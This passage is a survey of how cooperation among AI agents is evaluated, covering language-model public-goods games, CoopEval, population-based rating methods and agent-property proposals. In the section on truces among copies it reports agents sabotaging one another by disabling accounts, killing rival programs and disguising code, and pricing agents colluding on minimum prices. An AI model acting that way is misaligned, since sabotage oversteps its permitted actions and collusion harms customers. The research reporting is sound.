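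Tešić and colleagues describe a capability as intrinsic to a system, which means it should stay the same whatever tasks the evaluator includes. The profiles have not met that standard. The blocks used for testing seem to come from the same 51 scenarios as the blocks used for fitting, so the model was predicting further games with background populations it already had data on. Those predictions provide little evidence of how an entry would do with new populations.

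The choice of demands also depended on the contest, because Tešić and colleagues kept only those associated with lower scores among the top entries. They reasoned that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Different entries or background agents could have produced a different list.

Some of the ability names are ambiguous too. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism occurred in the same scenarios, so the ability called "time pressure" could equally be skill at choosing partners. The scenarios don't separate teaching from sanctioning either. New scenarios that separate these features might show that a label is wrong.

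The method could still produce a profile that carries over to new counterparts if the labels captured everything about the counterparts that affects an agent's score. The low accuracy for several entries suggests that the present labels do not. A stronger test would hold out all the scenarios with certain kinds of background agent, fit the profiles to the remaining scenarios, and then predict the scores in the held-out ones.

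## How language-model agents behave with different counterparts

The agents in Melting Pot had to learn each game before testing, but a language model needs only a written description of the rules. An evaluator can therefore test the same model with copies of itself, with scripted agents or with competing models, and compare the results. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tests the same five models in all three settings, using one game.

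### A game with a shared target

Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees all six contributions. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everybody's remaining money with probability p. An equal split of the target comes to 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

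If all six players pay 20, each keeps 20 for certain, and if none of them pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. The group does best by paying nothing when p is below one half and by paying exactly 120 in total when p is above it. Contributing can also be in a player's own interest, unlike cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If p is 0.9 and the other five pay 100 in total, a player who adds the last 20 keeps 20, while one who pays nothing keeps 4 on average.

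Contributing is a waste of money when p is zero, and also when the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer do so. These situations help distinguish a habit of contributing from a response to the stakes.

The study used one model from each of five companies, choosing models that a firm might plausibly run in large numbers. The models played 3,950 games, ten for each combination of model, line-up, prompt and risk level. In every round, each model received the rules and the full list of past contributions, but not the running total.

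### Six copies at one table

In self-play, the researchers varied the risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points:

| Model | Units paid per seat at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

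The last two columns cover all risk levels, for which the best possible average payoff is 25.5.

All the models except Grok 4.20 contributed almost the same amount at every risk level above zero. Their average contributions below and above a risk of 50% differed by at most 0.2 units, whereas the best amount for the group rises from 0 to 20. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

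Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target every time, but Grok's agents kept contributing after the pool had reached it and ended up with a quarter of Gemini's payoff. Qwen3-235B's agents usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds, but almost all of them contributed nothing in the tenth. Every Qwen group that missed the target would have reached it if each agent had repeated its previous move.

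### One model among scripts

The researchers then placed a single model at a table with five scripted partners, without telling it that they were scripts. Averaged over five risk levels, the model's seat paid the following totals:

| Model | Partners always pay 0 | Partners always pay 2 | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
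| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

Gemini contributes slightly more than Qwen when partners contribute their fair share, but Qwen contributes more than twice as much as Gemini when partners contribute nothing. In an evaluation that mixed both kinds of game, Gemini would rank as the more generous model only if more than 89% of the games had fair-share partners.

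For the four models other than Grok, the kind of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk and its interaction with the kind of partner explained at most 5%. For an agent that always made the most profitable choice, the kind of partner would have explained half the variation, and risk and the interaction the other half. These models therefore react much more to the other players than to risk.

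Grok's contributions depended mostly on its own opening move. It contributed 4 in the first round of about half its games and 2 in the rest, and then tended to repeat that amount. Across all the scripted games, the opening move accounted for 74% of the variation in its total contribution. With only a few games per partner, an evaluator could easily mistake this chance variation for a response to the partner.

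Models that adjust to their partners do not always adjust well. When the partners always paid 0, the target was out of reach from the start, and when they always paid 4, they reached it on their own. Paying nothing was the best choice in both cases, but the models paid something in all 500 of these games. Early payments are understandable, since the model did not yet know what its partners would do. But Qwen paid another 12.1 units per game after non-contributing partners had made the target unreachable, and Grok paid another 16.2 after generous partners had already secured it. Some of this waste may come from arithmetic errors, because the models had to add up the pool themselves.

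### Mixed tables

The most direct evidence about counterparts comes from tables that two models shared. The researchers played 1,500 such games, covering all ten pairs, every split of the six seats, and risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. Replacing a single seat with Qwen3-235B had very different effects on the other models' success:

| Model | Six seats of this model | Five seats and one Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
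| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 games | 30 of 30 games |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

In self-play at these risk levels, Claude Haiku and Gemini have the same success rates. With one Qwen partner, Gemini's success rate drops by 63 percentage points, while Claude Haiku's does not drop. If success rates met the additivity condition, the same partner would lower both equally.

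The difference comes from small overpayments. If six players each pay exactly 2 units per round, the pool holds 108 after nine rounds and needs 2 more from every player to reach 120. In that position, Qwen paid nothing in 92% of its decisions, and Gemini in 0.1%. If one player pays nothing and the other five pay 2 each, the pool ends at 118, which is 2 short. Claude Haiku tends to pay slightly more than its share, which leaves it with less money in self-play but covers the gap when a partner stops paying.

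Gemini's behaviour hardly changes between these groups. A single Gemini agent playing with five Qwen agents contributed 20.0 units on average, the same as in self-play. None of those 30 games reached the target. When the risk was 90%, Gemini's average payoff was 2, compared with 20 in self-play. An evaluation based on payoffs would therefore show a tenfold difference, even though Gemini's average contribution was the same.

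Other pairings also change behaviour. GPT-5.6 Luna paid 18.7 units per seat with one Grok seat in the game and 10.5 with five, because Grok's large payments made Luna's unnecessary. Six Qwen seats never reached the target at these three risk levels, but five Qwen seats and one Grok seat reached it in 25 of 30 games.

These figures also depend on the prompt. The standard wording hinted twice at an equal split. In self-play, removing the hints raised Qwen's average contribution from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and its groups then reached the target. The researchers did not repeat the mixed games with other wordings, so Gemini's 11 successes out of 30 might have been quite different under another prompt. Each model also occupied a block of adjacent seats, which makes it harder to separate the effect of partners from the effect of seat position.

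### Which model spreads

A score can also decide which agents people go on using. To study this, the researchers simulated a population in which agents copy those that earn more. The simulation draws tables of six at random and averages each model's payoff over the tables it could join, using the results of the real games. An agent then compares itself with another and is more likely to switch to the other's model if that one earns more. Occasionally a new model enters, and it either takes over the population or dies out. The model that held the population most often, with its share of the time, was:

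| Risk | Population of 6 | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen3-235B (89%) | Qwen3-235B (100%) |
| 50% | Qwen3-235B (66%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) |
| 90% | Qwen3-235B (47%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) |

In a population of six, all the agents play in one group. They share the same pool and face the same lottery, so whoever contributes less earns more, even if the whole group does badly as a result. At a risk of 90%, one Qwen agent among five Gemini agents earns 9.52 on average, while the Gemini agents earn 9.16.

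If the same Qwen agent is in a population with 29 Geminis, it still earns 9.52, because it always sits with five Geminis. But a given Gemini meets it 5 times in 29 and otherwise earns 20 at an all-Gemini table, so the average Gemini payoff is (24/29) × 20 + (5/29) × 9.16, or about 18.1. Qwen is 0.36 ahead of the Gemini average in the small population and about 8.6 behind it in the large one, although every agent plays as before.

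Gemini becomes the winner as soon as the population reaches seven or eight agents. The winner also depends on which models are available. GPT-5.6 Luna wins in the population of six at all three risk levels if Qwen is removed, and in the population of 30 at the two higher risk levels if Gemini is removed. Even with all five models present, Luna narrowly leads in the small population at the two higher risk levels when agents are much less sensitive to payoff differences.

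### Defection in the plain dilemmas

A reader who knew only the self-play results at high risk would probably conclude that current models are cooperative. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, leave the opposite impression. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, and told every model to maximise its own points. The four games were:

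- the prisoner's dilemma, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, or 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its counterpart;
- a three-player public goods game, in which contributions grow by half and the players share the result equally, whether or not they contributed;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each set a price and the one with the lower price takes business from the other;
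- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The models played every possible line-up three times. In a single round with no further rules, all the newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. The exception was GPT-4o (May 2024), which cooperated about half the time but contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

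The newer models almost never cooperate in these games, whatever the counterpart, so a change of population would mainly affect their points. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects earns 1 point against another defector and an average of 2 against an agent that cooperates half the time. If one of six equally common counterparts is GPT-4o, cooperating half the time, and the other five defect, the agent averages 7/6, or 1.17, which is what Gemini without reasoning scored. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replace the others. GPT-4o disappeared, and Gemini's score fell to 1.00.

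### Rules that support cooperation

The main purpose of *CoopEval* is to compare rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

- With repetition, the same players meet again and can see the last three rounds. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another.
- With reputation, players change counterparts every round but can see what the new counterpart did recently. A fuller version also includes what that counterpart's earlier partners had done.
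- With mediation, players can let a mediator move for them. They know its rule in advance, which might be to cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
- With contracts, players can agree on payments to one another that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposes its own version, the players vote, and they then play under the winning proposal. The researchers scaled the payoffs so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 the result when everyone cooperates. Averaged over the four games, the results were:

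| Added rule | All six models equally common | After better-earning models have spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, basic version | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The two columns use the same matches and score table and differ only in their weights. With repetition, that difference alone moves the average from 0.59 to 0.99. Someone could cite 0.59 as evidence that these models cooperate only some of the time, or 0.99 as evidence that they nearly always do.

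Tewolde and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these rules if repeated play is likely enough to continue. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so a selfish agent may cooperate with players who reciprocate and defect against those who never do, as tit for tat does.

Changing counterparts every round appears to weaken cooperation considerably, since reputation worked much less well than repetition. Under the reputation rules, models cooperated less with a counterpart that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time when the counterpart had just defected. However, reputation also gives the models more information to interpret, and fuller reputation records did worse than basic ones, so some of the loss may come from difficulty interpreting the records rather than from changing counterparts.

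Individual rankings also changed. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B ranked second-best when the six models were equally common and second-worst after the population had changed. Across games with contracts, Claude was sometimes too generous to GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which occasionally defected, and it did better once they became rare. Because each line-up played only three games, the researchers rely on aggregated results and do not claim that the result for any single pairing is statistically reliable. They state that an agent's performance in such games can only be measured relative to a population.

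### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The simplest explanation would be that the models differ, and no model appears in both studies. But the tasks also differed in several ways.

*CoopEval* tells each model to maximise its own points and replaces the names of the moves with neutral labels. The standard prompt in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* gives the player no goal. It says that the group "must" reach the target and calls the pool a "climate account". The researchers checked how much this matters by using neutral wording and adding that only the player's own final payoff counts. The average contributions per seat were:

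| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Own payoff stated, no risk | Own payoff stated, 10% risk | Own payoff stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When there was no risk, stating the goal nearly stopped Claude Haiku and Gemini from contributing and greatly reduced Qwen's contributions. Neutral wording alone had little effect, so the lack of a stated goal explains most of what the models contributed when there was no risk.

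At high risk, three of the models still contributed their full share when the prompt told them to care only about their own payoff, so the goal does not explain these results. Defecting always earns more in the plain prisoner's dilemma, but at a risk of 90%, a player whose partners contribute their share does best by contributing too. The same self-interested agent could therefore defect throughout the plain dilemmas and contribute in full when the risk is high. GPT-5.6 Luna comes closest to this pattern, with contributions that rise from almost nothing to 20 as the risk grows.

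Claude Haiku and Gemini fit it less well, because they also contributed about 20 units at a risk of 10%, when a group would do better on average by contributing nothing. A strong dislike of risk could explain this, as could a habit of contributing an equal share whenever there is a target. In separate questions, both models mostly identified the more profitable plan at low and high risk, but the agents that answered kept contributing about the same amount.

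The number of rounds also affects how agents behave. The collective-risk game lasts ten rounds and every player sees the history, whereas the plain dilemmas last one round. The models in *CoopEval* cooperated much more when the games were repeated.

The two studies are compatible. Neither can establish how cooperative current models are in general, because each measures behaviour under one set of incentives, instructions and counterparts. Running the same models through both games with the same stated goal would show how much of the remaining difference is due to the models.

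### Truces among copies

Both studies use small games with fixed moves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict in a setting closer to real work, where agents could write and run their own software.

Each episode involved three copies of one Claude model. All three had instructions to rewrite the same Python server program, but each in a different new language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Over four hours, agents from every model tested began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

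Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them into four groups by outcome. An episode was settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The rest never settled. For Mythos 5, one of the more capable models, 98% of the episodes were settled by truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or never settled.

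In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce with the others. An evaluator who counted any use of force as a failure would score these runs differently from one who looked only at how they ended.

The 98% is also a self-play figure, and Anthropic reports no mixed groups for this experiment. A truce needs the consent of all three agents, so it cannot be a property of one of them. If two Mythos 5 agents stood down while a Sonnet 4.6 agent carried on, the episode would count as settled by passivity, or by force if the Sonnet agent locked them out first. Mythos 5 might also persuade other models to agree to a truce. The sampling error is small with 120 episodes, but running more episodes with copies of Mythos 5 would not show which of these outcomes to expect in mixed groups.

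Copies of a model may agree unusually easily because they tend to have the same ideas. In one of the company's other experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to a branch of their code. In some Mythos 5 episodes, the three agents agreed to compare their programs' speed and keep the fastest, and the other two agents gave up their assignments. This solution works only if every agent accepts the contest and its result.

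Similarity can also make outcomes worse. When copies of the same model that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Results with copies could therefore overstate how well agents do in some situations and understate it in others.

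Agreement between agents is not always desirable. In one pricing game, three to eight sellers were each told to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. A test that counted only cooperation among the sellers would give them a high score, although their customers would pay more.

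### Working alone, in a group, and with a liar

In another experiment by Anthropic, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, whichever model it was. In groups, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and the other models only 17% to 36%. Testing the agents alone would therefore have shown almost no difference between Mythos 5 and the other models, although their group scores differed by about 50 percentage points or more.

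In the second experiment, the evaluator controlled the counterparts. One agent made a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle notice contradictions, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable.

As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The size of Mythos 5's lead therefore depended on the lying rate, which the evaluator chose. Anthropic reported the accuracy at each of several lying rates, so readers can see this dependence.

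## Attempts at a score that does not depend on the population

Anthropic reports a separate accuracy figure for each lying rate, so readers have several numbers to interpret. A context-free measure would replace them with one number that is the same for every population. The most direct way to get such a measure is to report the worst result that any counterpart could cause, instead of an average over counterparts.

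### The worst case

A game's security value is the largest average payoff that a player can guarantee, whatever the others do:

V = max_π min_j M(π,j).

Here π ranges over all policies a player could adopt, and j over all possible counterparts, including those no evaluator has listed. An agent's exploitability is the gap between V and its worst result, V − min_j M(i,j). In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, V is 0, and a player secures it by playing each move with equal probability. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, does worst against a counterpart that always plays paper. That counterpart wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

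This calculation doesn't require choosing a population, because the agent and the rules determine the worst counterpart. The result is also informative in a two-player zero-sum game, where the counterpart gains whatever the agent loses and so has a reason to make it lose as much as possible. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, accept that distance from equilibrium may be a sufficient measure in such games, because all equilibria are equally good. The score still measures only safety, since the random player gets a perfect score but never wins on average against anyone.

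Exploitability is also hard to compute. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) calls it intractable for the large games that usually interest researchers. Evaluators can search for strong attackers instead, but the result depends on which attackers they find.

With a third player, the worst case may be one in which the other two conspire. Suppose three players each choose left or right, and a player who ends up alone on one side gives 1 point to each of the others. If the other two secretly toss a coin to choose a shared side, the third player is alone half the time and loses 1 point per round on average. If they choose at random independently, the third player breaks even on average. The security value is −1, but whether an agent should expect to lose that much depends on whether its counterparts conspire.

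In mixed-motive games, the worst counterpart may be one that harms itself. Always defect is the worst counterpart for tit for tat and earns 14 points from it over ten rounds, when it could have earned 30 by cooperating. The worst results over all possible counterparts are:

| Strategy | Worst-case points | Worst-case cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 100% |
| Always defect | 10 | 0% |
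| Tit for tat | 9 | 10% |

If strategies are ranked by their worst-case results, always defect comes first on points. Always cooperate comes first on cooperation rate, although any defector can take all its points, and tit for tat looks almost as uncooperative as always defect. The worst case is a reasonable standard for conduct that nobody wants under any provocation, such as sabotage, but a poor one for cooperation, because a sensible agent stops cooperating with counterparts that exploit it.

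Worst-case scoring works badly in common-interest games too. A driver who always keeps left has a worst-case safety rate of 0%, because the other driver may keep right. A driver who picks a side by coin toss before each encounter has a worst-case rate of 50% and therefore ranks higher, even though they crash half the time with every other driver.

### Nash averaging

Rating methods keep the average and look for a less arbitrary way to set the weights. Elo predicts that player i will beat player j with probability

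1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each match, a player's rating changes by a constant, traditionally 16 or 32, times the difference between the actual and the predicted result. Beating a weak opponent therefore earns little, but extra copies of an opponent can still move the ratings.

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. It works as follows:

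1. Put the log odds of each agent beating each other agent in a table.
2. Imagine two players who each choose a mix of agents from the table, and find a mix that no other mix beats on average.
3. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Score each agent by its average result against that mix.

We can add a second copy of C to the earlier cycle, in which A nearly always beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A log odds of 4.6 corresponds to winning 99% of games.

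| Agent | with A | with B | with C | with copy of C | Equal weights | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 0 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 0 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unbeatable mix gives one third of the weight to A, one third to B, and one sixth to each copy of C. A's score is then 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, and the other agents also score 0. The copies share the weight that C had alone, so an evaluator could add a hundred more copies without changing any score.

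Under Nash averaging, adding copies of an agent doesn't change the scores, but removing an agent does. If the evaluator never tested C, the unbeatable mix is A alone, so A ranks first with a score of 0 and B scores −4.6. Without A, B ranks first, and without B, C does.

The scores can also jump after a small change in results. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which a first agent beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third narrowly beats the first. All three score 0. If the first instead narrowly beats the third, the second agent's score drops to about −1.5, although its own results have hardly changed.

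The same method can weight tasks. When the researchers applied it to 20 agents and 54 Atari video games, the human player tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that the programs' average had seemed superhuman because the collection included too many games that suited them. They also caution that the method is only as good as the data, takes an adversarial view, and removes control from users who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

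### Ratings for more players and mixed motives

Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Other games may have many equilibria with different payoffs, and the evaluator would have to choose one.

α-Rank avoids that choice by simulating evolution, much like the earlier simulation of how language models spread, but with a separate population for each seat in the game. Newcomers again either take over a population or die out. A member with payoff f copies one with payoff g with probability

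1 / (1 + e^(α(f − g))),

where α, the ranking intensity, sets how strongly payoffs matter. An agent's score is the share of time that the populations spend using it in the long run. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing.

With a large α, always defect ranks first in the three-strategy prisoner's dilemma table because the populations spend almost all their time on it. Tit for tat players can drift into always cooperating, since both strategies earn 30 points against tit for tat. Defectors then exploit the cooperators and take over. This can no longer happen if the evaluator deletes always cooperate from the table. A defector among tit for tat players earns 14 points instead of 30, whereas a tit for tat player among defectors earns 9 instead of 10. Chance can overcome the 1-point disadvantage much more easily than the 16-point one, so the populations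 now spend almost all their time on tit for tat.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extend the protection against copies to any number of players and any mixture of interests. Imagine a referee who draws a line-up at random and tells each player which agent to use. The referee's distribution σ is an equilibrium (a coarse correlated one) if no player would do better on average by ignoring the referee and always using the same agent. In a symmetric two-player game, agent i's deviation rating is the average change in payoff for a player who ignores the referee and always uses i:

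r(i) = Σ σ(a,b) · [M(i,b) − M(a,b)],

where a is the agent the referee assigns to the player and b the one assigned to its counterpart. Among all the equilibria, the method selects the one that makes even the most attractive switch as costly as possible, and then does the same for the agents whose ratings are not yet settled. No rating can exceed 0.

For the three-strategy table, the referee assigns tit for tat to both players about 40% of the time. In the other 60%, it assigns always cooperate to one player and always defect to the other, with each player equally likely to be the defector. A player who follows the assignments averages 27.0 points. A player who switches to always defect or to tit for tat averages 23.7, and one who switches to always cooperate averages 20.9. Always defect and tit for tat are therefore each rated −3.3, and always cooperate is rated −6.0.

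This is still a weighted average, minus a constant. The weights are about 30% always cooperate, 30% always defect and 40% tit for tat, and at these weights tit for tat and always defect tie. Without always cooperate, the method gives tit for tat a weight of one seventeenth, which is the crossing point from the earlier calculation, so the two tie again.

| Method | Top rank with all three strategies | Top rank without always cooperate |
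|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Always defect | Tit for tat |
| Worst-case points | Always defect | Always defect |
| α-Rank | Always defect | Tit for tat |
| Deviation rating | Tie between always defect and tit for tat | Tie between always defect and tit for tat |

The tie is accurate, because neither strategy is better with every counterpart, but it does not help anyone choose between them. Marris and colleagues got a similar result for language models when they treated LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, as a game in which two models compete on a task. In data from August 2024, four models with different strengths tied for first place. The researchers consider this appropriate when no model is best at everything.

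Experiments with deviation ratings in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where both players lose points if they choose the same move, also show the effect of missing agents. When the sample included many players who mostly chose paper, equal weighting ranked scissors first, but the deviation ratings stayed level. When the sample excluded players who mainly chose scissors, the cycle disappeared and the deviation ratings changed too.

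### Training methods as players

A rating of a single trained agent also depends on the luck of its training run. Li and Wellman address this by rating methods rather than individual agents. They compared 17 methods, including three simple scripts, in a game where two players bargain over three kinds of goods. Each player values the whole pool at 10 points but does not know how much the other values each item.

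The study took ten versions of each method, each from a different random seed, and measured the payoffs for every pairing. It then redrew the versions at random a million times and analysed the resulting table each time to show how much the ratings depend on the seeds. A method's main score was its regret, which is how far its payoff falls short of that of the best available reply to an equilibrium mix of methods.

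Regret and equally weighted average payoff gave different rankings. In the version without time pressure, the method G-Search-IDPPO fell from third by average payoff to eighth by regret, while R-NaD rose from sixth to third. Li and Wellman argue that easy wins over weak opponents inflate the average, and that such opponents should count for less because agents are less likely to meet them.

That argument depends on an assumption about the population. A shopping agent may deal mostly with badly designed sellers, and its owner will care how well it does with them. Li and Wellman allow for this and say that an evaluator who expects opponents with particular flaws should measure regret against those opponents.

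They also multiplied each method's payoff by its counterpart's, to see whether the method reached agreements that were good for both. A script that never accepts an offer earned more on average than one that always accepts, 4.0 points against 3.8. But when it played against the equilibrium mix, the product of the two payoffs was only 6.6, compared with 27.0 for the script that always accepts.

### A fixed reference population

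An evaluator can also accept the dependence and keep the population fixed, by testing every agent with the same counterparts in the same proportions. Scores from different laboratories are then comparable.

Such a population gets out of date. Tit for tat won Axelrod's second tournament but no longer won when 209 newer strategies were added. Developers can also tune their agents to a published pool, such as the partner pools used for ad hoc teamwork.

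An evaluator who replaces the pool can run a few agents on both versions and use the results to convert old scores into new ones. The conversion works for other agents only if scores are nearly additive. For example, if two agents each gain 5 points when they move to the new pool, the conversion adds 5 points to a third agent's old score. But that agent may lose points if it relied on exploiting the old counterparts and the new ones retaliate.

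Powers and Shoham (2005) make the choice of counterparts part of the standard itself. In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, they require a learning agent to do three things in a repeated game, and to do them quickly:

- With any counterpart from a named target class, its average payoff must approach that of the best response.
- With any other counterpart, its payoff must at least approach the security value.
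- With a copy of itself, its payoff must be close to the best possible, subject to the first two requirements.

The standard takes the target class as an explicit parameter, so a claim to meet it is incomplete unless it names the class. Powers and Shoham show that their algorithm meets the standard for stationary opponents, which choose their moves with the same probabilities in every round. In a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best response to every stationary opponent is to defect throughout. If the class also includes tit for tat, a successful agent has to recognise it and cooperate. A developer who named only stationary opponents could meet the first requirement with an agent that never cooperates with tit for tat.

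### Averages over random teams

The best evidence that an individual can make a stable contribution across different groups comes from studies of people. In *Team Players* (2021), Weidmann and Deming tested their participants individually. They then assigned each person at random to several teams and predicted each team's result from its members' individual skills. Some people consistently caused their teams to do better than predicted.

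These people also scored higher on a test of social intelligence, but not on IQ. Social skill, which the researchers estimated from the test and the team results together, raised team performance about as much as IQ did. Because teams were assigned at random, a person's repeated success is unlikely to come from better teammates.

The contribution is still relative to a population, here the other participants, who were working towards a shared goal. Random assignment balances the teammates each person meets, but they all come from the same pool. Suppose six drivers keep left and three keep right, and an evaluator pairs them at random many times. A left-keeper passes safely in 63% of pairings and a right-keeper in 25%. These rates would be highly repeatable and look like a difference in skill, but they would reverse in a pool of three left-keepers and six right-keepers.

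The link with social intelligence makes such an explanation less likely for Weidmann and Deming's result, because a person's score on the social intelligence test does not depend on who their teammates were. The link does not show that the same people would stand out in negotiations with opponents, or among people from a very different culture. A similar experiment with AI agents could estimate each agent's contribution in two pools of separately built agents and check whether the estimates agree.

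### Response profiles

A response profile lists the agent's results with each kind of counterpart instead of a single number. Readers can then weight these results to match their own situation and recalculate when the population changes. In a two-player game, the profile is the agent's row of the score table, which has only one entry per counterpart.

In larger groups the number of entries grows quickly. If k co-players can each be any of n models, and the order of the seats does not matter, the number of possible groups is

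(n + k − 1)! / (k! · (n − 1)!).

Five co-players drawn from five models can form 126 groups, while seven drawn from twenty models can form 657,800. At ten games per group, a full profile of one agent in the larger case would take almost 6.6 million games, at one level of risk and with one prompt. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is based on 3,950 games in total. Its tables with one or two models cover 21 of the 126 groups that any one of its models could meet.

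An evaluator can get by with less testing by grouping co-players according to their behavior. In the shared-pool game, a profile could record how a model responds to the total that the others have contributed, regardless of which models they are. This works only if the model reacts to totals alone. To test that, the evaluator could compare the model's responses to two groups that contribute the same total in different ways, such as five players who contribute 2 each, and two who contribute 4 each alongside one who contributes 2 and two who contribute nothing. The prosocial ability profiles from the Melting Pot contest used a similar shortcut, and their low accuracy for several entries shows how much information the labels can leave out.

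### Agent properties

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes studying the traits that lead agents to cooperation or conflict. The foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, doubts that more prisoner's dilemma experiments will help much. Such games are simple and appear in training data, their results change with the wording, and a model may cooperate because it plays badly or recognises that it is being tested.

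Under the proposal, some researchers would measure how strongly an agent has a property, and others would study how that property affects group outcomes. The proposal lists 27 properties in five clusters: motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitments, social norms, and strategy. The properties include altruism, spite, keeping commitments at a cost, and the ability to find equilibria. Evaluators could test each property with many different tasks, which makes the property easier to separate from general reasoning ability and from the effects of one game's wording.

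Some of these properties already refer to other agents. Impartiality concerns whether an agent cooperates better with some counterparts than with others for irrelevant reasons, and exploitability concerns what others can gain from the agent. In the later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), Cecilia Tilli distinguishes individual properties, which evaluators can observe in isolation, from interactive ones, which appear only in relation to other agents.

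A property of an individual agent may well not depend on the population. For example, a test of whether an agent can calculate an equilibrium needs no counterpart. But the effect of that ability on a group depends on who else is in it, so a measure of that effect still depends on the population. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and makes no claim about which properties are desirable. Altruism, for instance, helps a group of altruists but makes an agent easy for defectors to exploit.

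Tests of single agents also have a mathematical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats agents as programs that can send numbers to each other, and calls an agent safe in isolation if it is safe on every input when running alone. It constructs pairs in which each agent is safe in isolation but the two together are not. In a simple case, one agent would delete files only when another agent sends it a certain number, and the other agent's only action would be to send that number. An evaluator can test the pair as one larger agent, but the result then applies to the pair rather than to either agent individually.

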